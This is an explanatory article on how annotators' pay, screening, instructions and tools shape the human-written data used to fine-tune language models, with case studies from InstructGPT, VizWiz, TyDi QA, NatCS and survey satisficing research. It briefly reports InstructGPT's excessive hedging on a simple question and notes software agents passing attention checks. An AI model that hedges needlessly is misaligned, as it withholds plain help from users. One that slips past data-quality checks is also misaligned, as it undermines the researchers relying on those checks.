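# How payment and task design shape the human writing that AI models learn to imitate

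## How paid human writing becomes a training target

Human annotation is the paid work of writing, labelling and comparing text to train or test AI language models. The people who do it are called annotators or, in many papers, "labelers". A chatbot answers a question politely, keeps to the point and then stops in large part because annotators wrote answers of that kind, or picked them over other answers, while following written instructions under a contract. Developers often describe the resulting data as human preferences, or as examples of how people communicate, but annotators produce the data as part of a job, and the job affects what they write. Alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, relies heavily on methods that copy human behaviour, so it matters which parts of that behaviour come from the job rather than the people.

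### From web text to an assistant

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, developers adjust the model's parameters so that it gives high probability to the token that came next in a vast collection of text, much of it from the web. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, call the people who wrote that text "data subjects" and note that many of them do not know a developer has used their writing. They wrote for their own reasons, so pretraining text follows the conventions of forums, manuals and newspapers.

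A model that predicts web text well can still be a poor assistant. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's pretrained model GPT-3 the purpose of a list in a piece of code. It replied with four multiple-choice options without choosing one, as if the question came from an exam.

Supervised fine-tuning deals with this by training the pretrained model further on prompts paired with demonstrations, which are answers that annotators write for the model to copy. For the largest GPT-3 model, this stage took only 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for pretraining (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations a second).

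Developers usually train the model on comparisons next. The model produces several answers to one prompt, and an annotator picks the better one or ranks them all. Developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then tune the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It is appealing because, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

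### What fine-tuning on demonstrations aims at

Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives to answer y after prompt x. The model builds an answer token by token, so log π(y | x) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. With N demonstrations, fine-tuning looks for the parameters that maximise

(1/N) · Σᵢ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ)

or, which comes to the same thing, minimise this quantity with its sign flipped, the loss.

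Now let Q(y | x) stand for how often these annotators, doing this task for this pay, would produce answer y to prompt x. Q is P(answer | prompt, task, pay). With enough demonstrations the loss on a prompt settles at its expected value under Q, and that value splits in two (all sums run over the possible answers y):

−Σ Q(y | x) log π(y | x) = −Σ Q(y | x) log Q(y | x) + Σ Q(y | x) log [Q(y | x) / π(y | x)]

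The first term on the right is the entropy of Q, which measures how much the annotators' answers vary and doesn't depend on the model. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and π, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree on every answer. Training can lower only the divergence, so it pulls the model towards Q.

Suppose, for example, that 70% of the annotators' answers to a prompt open by restating the question. If a model restates it with probability p, its expected loss for that choice is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p). Using natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.76 at p = 0.9, with a minimum of 0.61 at p = 0.7. Minimizing the loss therefore teaches the model to restate the question as often as the annotators did, whether or not they also restate questions outside work.

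Q is therefore the imitation target, the pattern of human behaviour that the model is trained to reproduce. Q depends on the task and the pay, but the model receives neither as input. All the demonstrations in a batch are written for much the same task at much the same rate, so they don't show what the same people would write under other conditions. Someone whose neighbour asks whether rice left out overnight is safe to eat is likely to say "I wouldn't" or ask how warm the kitchen was. If the same person gets the question as a paid prompt, with an unknown reader, a page of guidelines on accuracy and harm, and a reviewer waiting, they are more likely to write three full sentences on food storage. Both answers are sincere, but only the paid one enters the dataset. Collecting ten times as many answers in the same way gives a more precise estimate of Q, but doesn't bring Q any closer to how people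 answer their neighbours.

The derivation describes a limit, and real training stops short of it or departs from it. A few thousand demonstrations cannot determine the answers to every prompt, so the model fills in the rest from pretraining. Developers also don't always stop training when the loss is lowest. Ouyang and colleagues went through their demonstrations 16 times, although the loss on held-out demonstrations was already getting worse after the first pass, because further passes improved both the reward model's scores and human ratings. The final standard was therefore annotators' approval of the answers, and the annotators were paid for those judgments too.

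### InstructGPT's annotators

This work produced InstructGPT, the historical template for the three stages, and OpenAI described its annotators in unusual detail. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose values and gather data, reports that OpenAI released no comparable information about the annotators for GPT-4 or its follow-up work.

OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data company. The researchers measured how often each candidate agreed with them about which texts were sensitive (toxic, sexual, violent, political and so on) and about how to rank several model answers by quality. They also scored the candidates' own answers to a few delicate prompts on a seven-point scale, and asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about. The researchers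 made the final choice subjectively, with soft cut-offs of 75% on both agreement measures and 6 out of 7 for the writing. Three-quarters of the 19 annotators who answered a voluntary survey were under 35; *Decoding Alignment* adds that 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree.

The annotators wrote prompts as well as answers. Few people were yet sending GPT-3 the kind of plain instruction that OpenAI wanted to train on, so the researchers had the annotators invent three kinds of prompt: arbitrary tasks, instructions with several worked examples, and prompts based on uses that applicants had described on the waiting list for OpenAI's service. Of the 12,725 prompts in the fine-tuning set, 11,295 came from annotators and 1,430 from customers. The annotators' prompts were less varied than their number suggests, because the researchers built several training items from one instruction by resampling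 its examples. Still, nearly nine in ten items contained a request that an annotator had made up without needing the reply.

Most of the answers were short, with a median of 18 tokens for annotators' prompts and 39 for customers' prompts. The gap suggests how much the choice of prompts, which is part of task design, can affect what "human answers" look like. It doesn't prove that people write less when they answer made-up questions, because the two sets of prompts asked for different things.

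One of InstructGPT's faults was excessive hedging. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately, then listed factors and possible outcomes. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging arose partly because they had told annotators to reward epistemic humility, and the reward model learned this preference. They did not test this by changing the instruction.

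OpenAI tested whether InstructGPT had merely fitted the tastes of 40 hand-picked people. A separate group of annotators, who had passed no screening test and produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original group. They also agreed with one another slightly more often, 77% of the time against 73%. This is decent evidence that screening did not select people with unusual preferences. It is weak evidence about the effects of the job itself, though, because the new group came from the same vendors and also did paid annotation, so most of the conditions stayed the same.

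Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to the preferences of a set of annotators, and that those preferences depended on the instructions, on who gave them and on "the context in which they received them (as a paid job)". They added that the model was also aligned to the preferences of the customers whose prompts they used, and to the researchers' own, since they wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. They called for more study of how instructions and interfaces affect the data.

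Whether this is a defect depends on the annotators' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, they may supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or they may have some authority to decide as representatives of the public. Selecting people who agree with the researchers fits the first role, in which the developer wants the task to strongly shape the writing. It becomes a problem when someone treats the same data as evidence of how people in general talk or what they want.

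### Data work in 2025 and 2026

Developers now buy much of this work from specialised companies. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) lists Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing among the firms that recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors to help train models. Mercor pays around 30,000 people by the hour, from lawyers to cooks and osteopaths, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) reports that specialists can expect offers of $100 an hour or more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising $400 an hour for attorneys.

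Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers*, a March 2026 feature for The Verge and New York Magazine (excerpted in Almost Social's weblog post *Tuesday, 10 March 2026*, 2026). One, a graphic designer, had tagged Instagram videos for Meta through Mercor at $21 an hour, alongside some 5,000 others. Mercor ended the project and then invited them to do the same job at $16 an hour.

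The work has changed since InstructGPT. On one Mercor project that Dzieza describes, hundreds of people each wrote a prompt, the ideal answer to it, and a detailed checklist of what made the answer ideal. A single task took several hours, and reviewers elsewhere then checked the result. The industry calls the checklist a rubric and the ideal answer a "golden output". Scale AI's *Rubrics as Rewards* explains how developers use the rubric in training. They score the model's answers against explicit criteria (facts to include, reasoning steps that matter, pitfalls to avoid), whereas plain RLHF uses a single verdict of better or worse. Much of this work is essentially editing, and Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes it in roughly those terms.

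A rubric lists what an answer should contain, so readers are unlikely to mistake it for natural speech. Golden outputs look like an expert's ordinary writing, but a writer who has the rubric at hand will produce answers that satisfy it, so Q becomes the distribution of answers that score well. Some tasks have no counterpart in ordinary writing. Dzieza found annotators writing "reasoning traces", which set out every step towards the golden output in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. Others wrote "stumpers", requests designed to make a model fail.

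The developer buying the writing influences it throughout the process. According to Lambert, the developer and the data company first agree on long instructions that cover priorities and corner cases. The company then delivers the writing in weekly batches, over about six weeks for a typical contract. The developer expects to discard more of the early batches while the two sides work out what they want. Annotators see little of this process, and those Dzieza spoke to knew the customer only as "the client" and could often only guess what their writing was for.

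Outsiders know even less about the data because, as Lambert notes, no openly released model as of 2026 has come with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them. How the workplace affects the data remains an open question.

### Four sources of influence

The answers in "human data" depend on the prompt, the writer, the task design, the payment and the writer's tools. The full training target is therefore P(answer | prompt, writer, task design, payment, tools). The shorthand P(answer | prompt, task, pay) omits the writer and the tools.

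"Who writes" covers the annotators' knowledge, background and first language, and any screening used to select them. Lawyers will write differently about a lease than cooks will, whatever terms they are hired on.

Task design is everything about the task except the pay, including the instructions and their examples, the prompts, the interface, the time limits and the review rules. For instance, OpenAI's labelling screen showed a total time near the buttons for submitting and skipping an item.

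Payment here means both how much workers are paid and what they are paid for. An hourly wage and a piece rate, which pays for each accepted item, can reward quite different ways of working even when workers earn the same total.

Tools are whatever the writer uses while working, from a search engine to a chatbot. Annotators have used them from the start. Some of InstructGPT's annotators, for example, used a translation service to judge simple instructions in languages they did not speak.

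In practice, these four influences occur together. Dzieza describes a retail expert whose task was to write prompts about analytics dashboards that would stump an AI model. Her target time per task fell from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half. She switched off the software that logged her hours, asked two chatbots how to phrase a request they could not answer, and had another make the result sound more human. Her prompts combine retail expertise with a good deal of machine-written text, and they were shaped by the requirement to stump a model and by the shrinking paid time. Someone who saw only the prompts in a dataset could not tell which of these influences produced a given sentence.

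To separate the effect of one condition from the others, researchers must change that condition and hold the rest constant. This is difficult with payment because a higher rate also attracts different people. If a project at $100 an hour yields better answers than one at $16, the higher rate may have made the same kind of writer more careful, or it may have attracted a different kind of writer. To find out which, an experimenter has to recruit the annotators first and then randomly assign their rates.

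## What natural communication is, and how task writing departs from it

To judge whether a job has changed how someone writes, a researcher needs to know how that person writes outside the job. Natural communication here means what people say or write for their own purposes, to someone who can respond, in a setting that would exist even if nobody collected the words. A customer who phones a bank about a lost card is communicating naturally, and so is the bank employee who takes the call. Payment alone doesn't make the employee's speech unnatural, even though the bank may also supply some of the phrases. The employee's side of the call is good evidence of how people talk in call centres, and it misleads only when someone treats it as evidence of how they talk elsewhere.

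Natural writing can also be formal. Raters for *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) ranked chatbot prompts by how likely a real person was to have typed each one. Under their guidelines, a professional tone or careful structure did not count against a prompt, because many real users write formal, detailed requests for help with an essay or a report.

### Ecological validity

Ecological validity is how closely behaviour in a study or task matches behaviour in the ordinary setting that the study or task is meant to represent. *User Willingness-aware Sales Talk Dataset* (2024) notes that the psychologist Egon Brunswik used the term more narrowly, for the correlation between a perceived cue and the thing it indicates. The broader sense is now common, and *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning, 2020) applies it to programs that people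 operate by speaking or typing ordinary sentences.

De Vries and colleagues give an example from MultiWOZ, a collection of typed dialogues about booking hotels, restaurants and trains. A participant whose instructions called for Chinese food in the south of the city wrote, "I need a place to dine at in the south that serves chinese." The request matches the instructions and is fluent enough, and two annotators labelling what the user wants would almost certainly agree. But the researchers suggest that most people would have said "Chinese restaurant" or "Chinese food".

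Quality control usually checks accuracy, fluency and agreement between annotators, which a reviewer can assess from the task and the answers alone. To assess ecological validity, the reviewer also needs a sample of what people say in the ordinary setting. Developers often lack such a sample and are paying annotators to write a substitute. A dataset can therefore pass all of its developer's checks even if it consists of sentences that nobody would produce unprompted.

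### Five departures from ordinary use

De Vries and colleagues begin with an ideal procedure, in which researchers would find people who need help with some task, record them doing it with a system that a hidden human operates, train a model on the recordings, and then ask the same kind of people whether the model helps. They list five ways in which datasets of the time fell short.

One departure is synthetic language, in which a program builds sentences from a grammar or templates. For example, a single question in the CFQ dataset asks whether someone's sibling married a certain person, influenced three members of a film's crew and influenced a particular director. The question follows the grammar but is hard to read.

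Other datasets have human speakers but an artificial task. In the game GuessWhat, one player asks yes-or-no questions to work out which object in a picture the other player has in mind. The questioner is really trying to find something out, but only for the game, and nobody needs software that can play it.

The writers may also not be prospective users. For Spider, a dataset of questions about databases, 11 computer science students wrote 20 to 50 questions for each of 200 databases, with instructions to cover various patterns in the query language SQL. The students were not trying to learn anything from the data. Some of their questions are close to word-for-word translations of SQL, including the column names.

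Scripts and priming limit what happens in a conversation and suggest how to word it. MultiWOZ participants received a script with their preferences and a fallback, such as booking two nights if three were unavailable. The search for a hotel therefore never takes more than two attempts, and no one changes their mind about a restaurant after seeing the train times. (Participants also copied the script's wording, a form of instruction bias.)

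Finally, single-turn interfaces can spoil otherwise sound data. Google's Natural Questions consists of queries that people typed into a search engine because they wanted answers, but each query stands alone. People tend to ask questions in series. In one small collection of conversations with a database, cited by de Vries and colleagues, 36% of the questions made sense only in light of what came before.

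Payment is not one of the five departures on the list, and all five could occur without it. An unpaid volunteer with the MultiWOZ script would face the same fallback and the same odd phrases. However, the list is a classification drawn from examples, and de Vries and colleagues acknowledge that several departures often occur together and are hard to separate. Measuring their effect requires a comparison with people who had a need of their own.

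### Questions that nobody needed answered

Visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a picture, offers such a comparison. The main dataset, VQA, was created partly to help people with impaired sight, and contains more than 750,000 questions. Crowdworkers with good eyesight wrote them about pictures from an existing collection. The instructions described a robot that could recognise objects, scenes and expressions, and said, "Your task is to stump this smart robot!" A good question was one that any person could answer at a glance but the robot would probably get wrong.

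In *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) collected questions that blind people had asked through VizWiz, a phone app released in 2011. Users took a photograph, recorded a spoken question and got an answer, often from a human helper. After removing anything that might identify or embarrass someone, the researchers had 31,173 questions. The most common question was "What is this?" Users also asked for the expiry date on a carton, the setting of an oven or the colour of a garment, and 21% of the questions required reading text.

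VizWiz and VQA questions are about the same length, but they open differently. In VizWiz, 27.9% of questions begin with a word that opens fewer than 5% of all questions, compared with 13.4% in VQA. People using VizWiz sometimes said "Hi", "Okay" or "Please" first, or the recording started after they had begun to speak. For 28.6% of VizWiz questions, at least half the crowdworkers who saw the question judged it impossible to answer from the photograph, because the image was blurred, a finger covered the lens, or the label was on the other side.

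In Gurari and colleagues' tests, models of the day trained on VQA scored about 0.14 out of 1 on VizWiz questions. The same models trained on VizWiz scored about 0.47, and people scored 0.75. On yes-or-no questions, the VQA-trained models did almost exactly as well as models trained from scratch on VizWiz, but these questions made up under 5% of the total. About three-quarters of the overall improvement came from learning to recognise when a photograph could not answer the question. VQA gave models almost no chance to learn this, because crowdworkers looking at a clear picture had no reason to ask about something it didn't show.

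It would be wrong to put the whole gap down to the instruction about the robot. VizWiz users spoke rather than typed, took their own pictures, couldn't see them, and were not at work. The comparison measures the combined effect of several departures, with payment among the differences. (The answers in the VizWiz dataset came from paid crowdworkers too; only the questions came from people who needed help.)

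Comparing two sets of written questions comes closer to isolating task design. For SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia, crowdworkers read a paragraph and then wrote questions that it answered. *TyDi QA* (Clark, Choi and colleagues, 2020) was designed to collect questions from people who did not yet know the answer. Annotators saw only the first 100 characters of an article and were asked to write questions that interested them and that the snippet did not answer. The questions could be far from the article's topic, so someone who saw the opening of the article on apples might ask what disease Steve Jobs died of. Other annotators then looked for an answer in the Wikipedia article that a Google search returned.

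In the English data, the mixture of questions changed considerably:

| Question | SQuAD | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|
| What | 51% | 30% |
| How | 12% | 19% |
| Who | 11% | 9% |
| When | 8% | 14% |
| Where | 5% | 14% |
| Yes or no | under 1% | 10% |

The vocabulary also changed. Clark and colleagues counted the words that each question shared with the text around its answer, leaving out very common ones. The English average was 0.38 for TyDi QA and 1.52 for a sample of SQuAD questions. People who have just read a paragraph borrow its words in their questions, so a model can find the answer by matching words. Without having read it, they have to guess at the vocabulary and often leave the question vague. For example, "What is sugar made from?" could be answered with a plant or a chemical formula.

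Having seen the answer doesn't explain all of this difference. SQuAD required every answer to be a stretch of text from the paragraph, so yes-or-no questions did not fit easily, while TyDi QA accepted "yes" and "no" as answers. The rise in yes-or-no questions from under 1% to 10% may owe more to this change in answer rules than to curiosity, though answer rules are also part of task design. TyDi QA has limits too, since its guidelines discouraged questions about opinions and chatty ones such as "Who is your favorite football player?"

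No single mixture of question words marks natural speech, so a dataset has to match the particular setting it stands for. Most questions in VizWiz begin with "what", whereas openings such as "how many" and "is it" were more common in questions written by sighted crowdworkers. Fewer "what" questions therefore do not necessarily mean more natural questions. A blind person holding an unknown tin needs to find out different things from a curious person reading about apples.

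SQuAD's crowdworkers were paid. Clark and colleagues call their writers annotators but don't report whether they paid them. If they did, whether writers were paid can't explain the contrast between the datasets. The contrast would more likely come from task design, meaning what the writers could see, what the instructions asked for and which answers the format allowed. Even then, the comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of task design, because the writers, the articles and probably the rates of pay also differed.

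Even unanswerable questions differ depending on whether someone wrote them for a task or wanted the answer. SQuAD's second version includes unanswerable questions that annotators wrote to look answerable, for instance by swapping one name for another. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, compared these with unanswerable questions in TyDi QA and Natural Questions, which people asked because they wanted to know something the article didn't cover. Given the text, models could tell answerable from unanswerable questions 94% of the time in SQuAD, but only 79% in TyDi QA and 83% in Natural Questions. Part of the gap is due to length, as SQuAD supplies one paragraph and Natural Questions an average of 131. But people's real confusions are also messier than invented ones. For example, one searcher asked which Harry Potter film came out in 2008, when the studio had postponed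 that year's film to 2009.

### Conversations written to order

When someone asks a friend whether they want dinner, the friend may answer "I'd rather just go to bed", which means no without containing the word. For *I'd rather just go to bed*, Louis, Roth and Radlinski (2020) had crowdworkers write more than 34,000 such replies. The workers read a yes-or-no question from an imaginary friend, neighbour or colleague and had to answer without "yes", "no" or similar words, but they did not have to give their real opinion.

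In an early pilot, some replies were far too long. One person, asked a question that a friend might answer in three words, began "I can tell you, without a shadow of a doubt" and went on to explain how much they enjoyed sitting at their computer. Louis and colleagues added an instruction to keep the conversation casual and used it in all the later tasks. They checked samples of the results but ran no controlled test, so there is no measure of how much the instruction helped. It is also unclear why people wrote so much. They may have wanted to show effort to whoever was paying, or found it hard to answer briefly without saying "yes" or "no".

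Five annotators judged the meaning of each reply in the finished collection, and with broad categories all five agreed on 71% of them. That is evidence that readers understand the replies in the same way, but not that friends talk like this. In one respect they clearly don't. Early research that Louis and colleagues cite found that about 13% of answers to yes-or-no questions in face-to-face and telephone conversation were indirect, whereas all the answers in the collection are, because the task required it. The task also required each writer to supply five questions per situation, a quota that friends in conversation don't have, and this affected what people asked. The obvious questions tended to come first, with 25 of 100 people asking whether the friend liked spicy food. The later ones were more complex and, for the researchers, more interesting.

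Some projects save money by hiring one person to write both sides of a conversation. *Talking to myself* (2018) compared these "self-dialogues" with conversations between two crowdworkers and judged the self-dialogues better. In most of the two-person conversations, one participant either needed a lot of clarification or had little interest in the topic and nothing useful to contribute. These are faults in a dataset meant to keep a chatbot on topic, but they are also common in ordinary conversation, where neither person knows what the other is thinking.

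*Conversational Feedback in Scripted versus Spontaneous Dialogues* (Pilán, Prévot and colleagues, 2023) compared film and television subtitles with spontaneous conversation across eight languages. It counted the signals by which listeners show whether they are following, such as acknowledgements ("mm-hm", "right") and requests for clarification. These signals were much rarer in the subtitles. A scriptwriter, or a crowdworker writing both halves of a chat, already knows what both speakers mean and can leave out the exchanges they would need to understand each other. Dialogues generated by standard language models were much closer to the subtitles than to the spontaneous conversation.

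Written messages between people are irregular in form and timing. In *REALTALK* (2025), ten pairs of people exchanged messages for 16 to 21 days. They made typos, used abbreviations and sent several messages in a row. Half of the replies came within about two and a quarter minutes, but the slowest took nearly 28 hours, a delay that a task with a timer and a submit button does not allow.

Developers use models that play the user to test chatbots cheaply, and recent work has compared these simulators with real users. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), ordinary assistants told to act as users covered the points they were supposed to raise but struggled to sound natural. Models fine-tuned to imitate users mostly did the reverse. Real conversations led the best simulator by 28.2% in naturalness and 8.0% in coverage. These figures describe models and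 can't be applied to hired writers, but the result is a reminder that completing an assigned conversation is separate from sounding like someone who wanted to have it.

The most informative comparison for hired writers involves customer service calls. *NatCS* (Gung, Moeng and colleagues, 2023) compares transcripts of real calls to five call centres with four earlier datasets of dialogues about everyday tasks. These include MultiWOZ and the self-dialogues from *Taskmaster-1* (2019), in which crowdworkers imagined a phone call to an assistant and wrote both parts. Gung and colleagues then hired fluent English speakers through a vendor, at an hourly rate they describe as competitive, to produce new conversations. Some acted out calls in pairs, and others wrote both sides as if speaking.

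They mainly changed the instructions. After studying ten real calls from one call centre, they listed things people do on the phone and set a minimum share of conversations that had to include each one: 60% for small talk, 20% for a correction of something said earlier, and 5% for frustration. People writing alone also had to include hesitations, rambling and sounds such as "uh huh".

| | Turns per conversation | Turns that advance the task | Perplexity | Realism, 1 to 5 |
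|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier datasets | 14–22 | 53–71% | 4.9–10.4 | 2.9–3.4 |
| NatCS | 60–72 | 43–45% | 11.6–11.7 | 4.1–4.3 |
| Real calls | 53–100 | 28% | 15.5 | 4.7 |

Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict. It is the exponential of a language model's average loss per token, so a perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. The figures here come from a small model that Gung and colleagues first trained on each dataset in turn. The realism scores are six dialogue researchers' ratings of short excerpts, and they cover only two of the four earlier datasets.

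Under the researchers' scheme, more than 70% of the turns in a real call don't advance the customer's business. People greet each other, wait while the computer loads and explain how the problem came about. In the earlier datasets, most turns do advance the customer's business. Real callers were also wordier than the invented ones, and their vocabulary was, if anything, less varied, so a reviewer who cut repetition and padding from a hired writer's dialogue would make it less like a phone call.

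NatCS shows that paid writers can come much closer to ordinary talk when the task asks them to. It doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to the instructions. The earlier datasets came from different workers, and Taskmaster-1 recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, which normally pays by the task rather than the hour, so the form of payment probably changed along with the design. There was no improvement on one measure, because without the extra training the Taskmaster-1 self-dialogues were slightly harder for the language model to predict than NatCS. Some of the natural features are also there only because the instructions required them. Workers who were told to show frustration complained without being frustrated, so a count of complaints in NatCS would mostly measure the quota.

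Developers continue to hire people to write natural conversation. For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) recruited professional writers through Upwork, at market rates, to produce dialogues on tasks such as choosing a phone, cancelling a subscription and planning a trip. The team told the writers to be natural and casual and let them stop wherever the conversation seemed to end. Proofreaders checked each dialogue for naturalness, and the team revised or removed repetitive ones. The conversations average 11.3 turns, which Subasic and colleagues consider realistic because dialogues between people in the available datasets rarely exceed 20. But hired people wrote several of those datasets for research, and the real service calls that Gung and colleagues studied averaged at least 53 turns. Typed exchanges may well be shorter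 than phone calls. Still, when the standard for realistic length comes from earlier task writing, new task writing can meet it without resembling ordinary conversation.

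## Satisficing: doing enough for the work to be accepted

Satisficing means giving an answer that is just good enough when more effort would have produced a better one. Hired people can do this because most prompts have several acceptable answers, some of which take much less effort than others. Written instructions specify what to produce, but they don't determine how hard people will try.

The economist Herbert Simon developed the idea of satisficing in the 1950s to describe how people decide when looking for the best option takes time. Someone selling a house can't wait to see every future offer, so they may set a minimum acceptable price and take the first offer that meets it. Doing this isn't lazy or dishonest. In paid annotation, though, the annotator doesn't set the minimum standard alone, because a reviewer decides what to accept.

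### Krosnick's account of survey answers

In 1991 Jon Krosnick, a psychologist who studies surveys, used Simon's idea to explain poor answers to questionnaires. A full answer takes four steps. The respondent works out what the question means, searches memory for anything relevant, combines what they find into a judgment, and matches the judgment to one of the options. In weak satisficing, the respondent takes all four steps but cuts the middle two short, perhaps accepting the first option that seems reasonable or agreeing with any statement they are given. In strong satisficing, they skip the search and the judgment. They may say "don't know", give every item in a list the same rating, or pick at random.

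In Krosnick's theory, three conditions make satisficing more likely: a difficult task, low ability and low motivation. Difficulty depends on factors such as how clear the wording is and how much the respondent has to remember. Ability includes practice in thinking about the topic. Motivation depends on fatigue, whether the survey seems worthwhile and whether the topic matters to the respondent. *Satisficing*, an early report on survey answers, associates the behaviour with people who find the topic unimportant and warns that it can badly distort correlations in survey data.

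Annotation can easily meet all three conditions. The guidelines may be long, the subject may be unfamiliar, and the annotator may have no use for the answer. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) applies Krosnick's work to annotators and adds that survey respondents sometimes go further and give incorrect answers to shorten the questionnaire. An annotator could likewise mark a harmful text as harmless because choosing "harmful" would bring up five more questions.

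### Telling it apart from other causes of poor answers

Whether an answer is satisficing depends on what the same person would have written if they had tried harder, which nobody can observe. Several other causes can produce an answer that looks the same.

A single wrong answer doesn't show that someone was satisficing, because careful people also make mistakes. Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, reworded the questionnaire item "I don't talk a lot" because a participant might miss the "don't" and so agree with two opposite statements. Someone who did miss it may have misread one item, or may have stopped reading properly ten items earlier. A pattern of such answers, especially towards the end of a long task, suggests satisficing.

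Lack of skill is harder to separate from satisficing, because low ability is also one of Krosnick's conditions for it. Kay asked participants whether they were a large language model, and 27% of one group of 400 Mechanical Turk workers answered "English". Kay suggests they thought the question was about the language they spoke. That answer could have come from someone with little English who was trying their best, or from a fluent speaker who skimmed the question.

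Fraud means getting paid under false pretences, and it can take a lot of effort. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes tests that Leib Litman, a cofounder of the recruitment company CloudResearch, ran on Mechanical Turk accounts with a history of bad data. When shown pictures of objects such as an eggplant, 96% of these respondents gave the Indian-English name ("brinjal"). Litman also found people buying and selling worker accounts on Facebook. The respondents said yes more often than no. Agreeing with everything is a standard sign of satisficing, but it is also a sensible way to qualify for more paid surveys.

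Finally, a non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of rating a routine greeting, which offers no basis for a preference. An annotator who picks one of two such greetings in two seconds loses nothing by hurrying. Choosing that quickly between two long medical answers is satisficing if reading them would have shown that one was wrong. Political questions fall in between. Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue that most people answer them using whatever ideas come to mind first. More thought might well change such an answer, but it might also create an opinion that the person didn't have before.

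### Detection methods and their gaps

Researchers developed most methods for detecting satisficing for questionnaires with fixed options. The best known are attention checks, which typically tell participants to select "strongly agree" or leave a box blank, to catch people who answer without reading. But experienced participants learn to recognise the usual checks. *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* raises the concern that most Mechanical Turk users can pass common checks yet fail less familiar ones. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, cite a study in which 15% of respondents gave incoherent answers; about 2% of the whole sample did so and still passed the checks. Checks can also fail people who are paying attention. One participant, shown the statement "All my friends are aliens", objected that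 everybody is an alien if there is life elsewhere. Software agents now pass ordinary checks too, according to *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026).

Minimum reading times exclude participants who finish too quickly to have read the questions. Douglas and colleagues set a minimum of three minutes for a survey with 106 items and a short video, which allows roughly one second per item. Researchers can't tell from this limit whether slow participants were paying attention, since they may have left the page open while doing something else. The median participant in the survey took 619 seconds on Mechanical Turk and 625 on Prolific, a rival platform, but the Mechanical Turk group did much worse on most other measures.

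Another method checks for "straightlining", which is giving the same answer all the way down a list. Some participants avoid detection by switching between "agree" and "strongly agree", which Kay calls bandlining. The check also misses random answers. *Scrollytelling as an Alternative Format for Privacy Policies* (2026) reports no strong evidence of straightlining in a pilot on Prolific, but signs of random answering.

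Asking the same question twice catches people who answer at random. Douglas and colleagues asked whether the government should invest in green energy, then asked again 21 questions later. Someone who agrees with everything would pass this check, but would contradict themselves on opposite statements such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". For choices between two model answers, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest randomising the order. This would reveal an annotator who keeps picking whichever comes first, but not one who picks at random.

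All these methods work best on strong satisficing. An annotator who reads the instructions, thinks briefly about the question and takes the first decent option will usually pass them all.

### How careful crowdworkers are

Crowdworkers have sometimes been more attentive than unpaid participants. In November 2013, 396 Mechanical Turk workers took an unsupervised online survey for 30 cents each, and 85 psychology students took it for course credit. A sentence inside a large block of instructions told them to ignore a question about sports and write "I read the instructions" instead. Among the workers, 95% did so, compared with 39% of the students. With a trick question new to both groups, 96% of the workers and 26% of the students passed.

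One explanation is that workers had learned to search long instructions for traps, since some researchers paid only those who passed. A third experiment therefore hid the request in a three-sentence introduction to questions on topics such as age and politics. It was followed by 25.5% of workers and 2.2% of students. The workers also responded more strongly than the students to a small wording change in a separate, trap-free question about the price of a soda. They seem to have read more carefully, although three-quarters still missed the request in the third experiment. All the workers had approval ratings of at least 95%, so they weren't representative of the platform's workers.

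People who skip the instructions may still pay attention to the questions. In a study reported in The Psychologist, students on campus, students elsewhere and 246 Mechanical Turk workers all did well at spotting duplicate items. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), which followed crowdworkers over long periods, found that satisficing affected only a small portion of them.

In *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation*, Cohen, Lempert and colleagues (2026) list studies that recorded a rise in low-quality answers on Mechanical Turk from mid-2018 and a fall in attentiveness after the pandemic began. They explain that approval ratings did not prevent this because academic researchers are expected to pay everyone who finishes, so a careless worker can keep an excellent rating.

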